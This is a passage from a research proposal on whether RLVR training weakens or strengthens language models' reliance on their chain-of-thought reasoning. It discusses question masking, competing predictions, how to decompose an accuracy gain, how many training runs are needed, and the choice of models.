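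This comparison doesn't establish that training created a stronger habit of using the text, because each model was tested under its own training conditions and only one could see the question. The result for sums is more informative. Replacing 20% of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, even though one could still see the numbers. The model trained with the question visible therefore depended on its written steps about as much as the model that had no alternative, as the preservation view predicts for tasks that need steps. However, the team did not report the same test before training, and its reward was based on the probability of the correct answer rather than on whether the model's final answer was right.

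Masking is a gentler way to block the question because the question stays in the context. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied a mask to Llama-3.1-8B without any extra training. On easy science questions, accuracy went from 92.2% to 93.4%, while the score for answers that change when dots replace the reasoning rose from 0.042 to 0.610. Since the mask changed this score with identical weights, researchers running the proposed experiment should lift it for every test so that they measure the effect of training and not that of the mask.

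Deleting the question forces the answer to come from the reasoning text alone. With masking, information about the question can still reach the answer through the activations at the reasoning tokens, as *CASE* acknowledges. Testing the model with a chain written for a different question would help detect this, because a model using that information would keep its answer when the text changed. *CASE* reports better accuracy and higher reliance scores with masking than with deletion, so masking is the better default. Training a smaller group with deletion would show how much the information carried by the activations matters.

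Masking also poses practical difficulties. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026), on a robotics model with a similar bottleneck, warns that imposing a hard mask from the start can make training unstable, and phases it in. *How Do Humans Write Code?* (2024) used a mask only in the middle of fine-tuning, so that the model finished training with the same access it would have in use. It also notes that transformers attend heavily to the first few tokens of any sequence. The mask should leave those tokens visible, which is harmless if they contain a general instruction and not the question.

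Even successful blocking would show only that the reasoning text is sufficient for the answer. As Viteri and colleagues point out, a model could work out the answer while reading the question, then write a chain to match. Measuring the model's accuracy without reasoning helps check for this, because a model that cannot answer directly is unlikely to have worked out the answer before writing the chain.

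### What each position predicts

The table gives each view's prediction for how reliance changes from the starting model.

| Group | Erosion view | Preservation view | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | Falls | Falls | Falls where direct answers are learnable |
| SFT on traces | Holds or rises | Rises where steps help | Rises most if the model lacked a written method |
| RLVR with reasoning | Falls as direct answering improves | Rises where steps help, falls only elsewhere | Rises if the model already writes usable steps, otherwise stays low or falls |
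| RLVR without reasoning | Falls, with final accuracy close to RLVR with reasoning | Falls, with much lower final accuracy wherever steps help | Falls, with an accuracy gap that depends on the starting reasoning |
| Random rewards | Little change | Little change | Little average change, but large differences between starting models |
| Blocked question | Holds or rises | Rises about as much as in ordinary RLVR where steps help | Rises if the model already writes usable steps, otherwise accuracy stalls |

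The two SFT groups and the random-reward group are included to rule out other causes and do little to distinguish between the three views. The views differ most on RLVR with reasoning and on how much blocking the question matters.

The erosion view would be refuted if RLVR with reasoning raised direct-answer accuracy by, say, 30 points at the middle level and the model still followed chains written for a different question at least as often as before. The model would then have learned to answer well without a chain but kept using the chain when it had one. This test is fair only if the starting model followed those mismatched chains often enough for a drop to show.

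The hard level is the strongest test of the preservation view, because SFT on traces has shown that written steps raise accuracy there well above direct answering. The starting model must also write a correct solution occasionally, perhaps once in 50 attempts, so that the reward has something to reinforce. If reliance on the written steps still falls under RLVR with reasoning, and stays down after accuracy levels off, the reward has failed to strengthen useful reasoning that the model could already produce.

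The conditional view could be made to fit any result after the fact, so its supporters should state in advance what difference they expect between starting points. The view would be refuted if reliance on the chain of thought changed by about the same amount (within five points, for instance) at all three levels of difficulty, with or without earlier training on worked solutions.

### Splitting an accuracy gain

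The transplants can also divide an accuracy gain between better reasoning and a better answering model. Suppose RLVR raises accuracy from 40% to 75%, and the transplants give these invented figures:

| | Untrained model's reasoning | Trained model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model answers | 40% | 70% |
| Trained model answers | 65% | 75% |

If we change the reasoning first, accuracy rises by 30 points, and changing the answering model then adds 5. If we change the answering model first, it adds 25 points and the better reasoning adds 10. The reasoning therefore accounts for either 30 or 10 points of the same 35-point gain, depending on the order. Adding the two separate improvements, 30 and 25, gives 55 points, which is 20 too many. That discrepancy is the interaction:

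75 − 70 − 65 + 40 = −20.

Even if the two changes worked independently, they would fix some of the same problems. The untrained model fails on 60% of problems. Better reasoning removes half of those failures, and a better answering model removes 25 of every 60. If the two were independent, 17.5% of problems would remain unsolved and accuracy would be 82.5%, not the 95% that simple addition gives. Chance overlap therefore accounts for 12.5 of the 20 points. The other 7.5 suggest that the two changes tend to fix the same problems, as they would if the trained model had learned to do internally the steps it now writes out in its reasoning.

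The interaction can also be positive. If better reasoning alone raised accuracy from 40% to 45%, and a better answering model alone raised it to 42%, but both together raised it to 75%, the interaction would be +28 points. This could happen if training produced abbreviations that only the trained model could read. Most of the gain would then depend on having both parts together.

Averaging over the two orders gives parts that always sum to the total gain. In the first example, the reasoning gets (30 + 10)/2 = 20 points and the answering model gets (25 + 5)/2 = 15. But the average can hide a large interaction between the two changes. For Li and colleagues' image-scoring results, it splits the 7B model's gain almost equally, although either change alone produced nearly all of it. At 32B, it assigns 77% of the gain to the reasoning, and the interaction is much smaller. Researchers should therefore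 publish all four figures.

The answering model's share also combines two skills, answering directly from the question and using the reasoning text. A third column, where the model gets no reasoning, would help separate them. If accuracy in that column rose from 30% to 60%, better direct answering could explain the whole 25-point improvement on the old reasoning. If it stayed at 30%, the model probably got better at using the text.

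### How many training runs?

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used the variation between repeat runs of one recipe as the baseline for judging every other effect. That variation was about twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. *SD-Search* (2026) trained three systems five times each on Qwen2.5-3B and found somewhat more variation with reinforcement learning than with SFT.

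If results within each group have a standard deviation of σ points, the number of runs per group needed to detect a difference of d points is roughly

n = 15.7 σ²/d²,

for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points across three seeds on Qwen3-4B-Base, with one of 6.9. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about six runs per group if σ is 3, and about 30 if it is 6.9. These figures describe accuracy, and reliance may vary more, so pilot runs should estimate its spread separately.

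Eight runs per group would be a reasonable start. With six groups and three difficulty levels, that makes 144 runs for one task, plus 24 that start from the model first trained on worked solutions. Viteri and colleagues needed about ten hours per run, so the total would be about 1,700 hours on similar hardware, though SFT should take less time.

The random-reward group may need more runs, because some can take off while others don't. If half take off, as they did at the OLMo-2 checkpoint described earlier, the chance of seeing none take off is 12.5% with three runs and about 0.4% with eight. An average would describe neither kind of run, so it would be more useful to plot each run's reliance against its direct-answer accuracy.

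### Open checkpoints and larger models

Olmo-3-7B is a good candidate for the starting model. Dalton chose it because it was the only open-weight model he knew of with a reasoning version and a complete public record of its later training stages. Researchers can search its training data for their test problems and start all six groups from its SFT checkpoint. The released DPO and RLVR checkpoints cannot replace new runs, because the data and settings changed along with the training method.

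The SFT checkpoint has already trained on a lot of mathematics and reasoning, so it may rely on written steps more than a less prepared model would. Because Dalton's RLVR checkpoint often failed to finish long sums, the experiment should count unfinished responses as wrong and report their number.

Olmo-3's response to random rewards is uncertain. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards do not artificially raise its scores, but Mao and colleagues found large gains in some runs that started from checkpoints late in its mid-training. Their use of narrow, synthetic tasks may explain the difference. The proposed experiment would use similar tasks, so a pilot should test random rewards on the exact starting checkpoint.

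Results from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters might not apply to frontier models. In the image-scoring experiment, the 32B model kept following swapped reasoning after training, while the 7B models largely stopped. Frontier models can also write much longer reasoning, be trained on many rewards at once, and answer harder questions without writing out steps. For example, a large model may not need the written steps that a small model needs to add 15 numbers.

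The relationship between direct answering and reliance might hold in frontier models even if the results for a particular task do not. To check, researchers could repeat two groups, RLVR with reasoning and the blocked question, at about 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, adjusting the difficulty so that each model starts with the same direct-answer accuracy. If reliance changed the same way at all three sizes, extrapolating to frontier models would be more credible, though still risky because they are so much larger. If the direction of the change varied with size, only developers with access to frontier weights and training checkpoints could settle the question for their own models.
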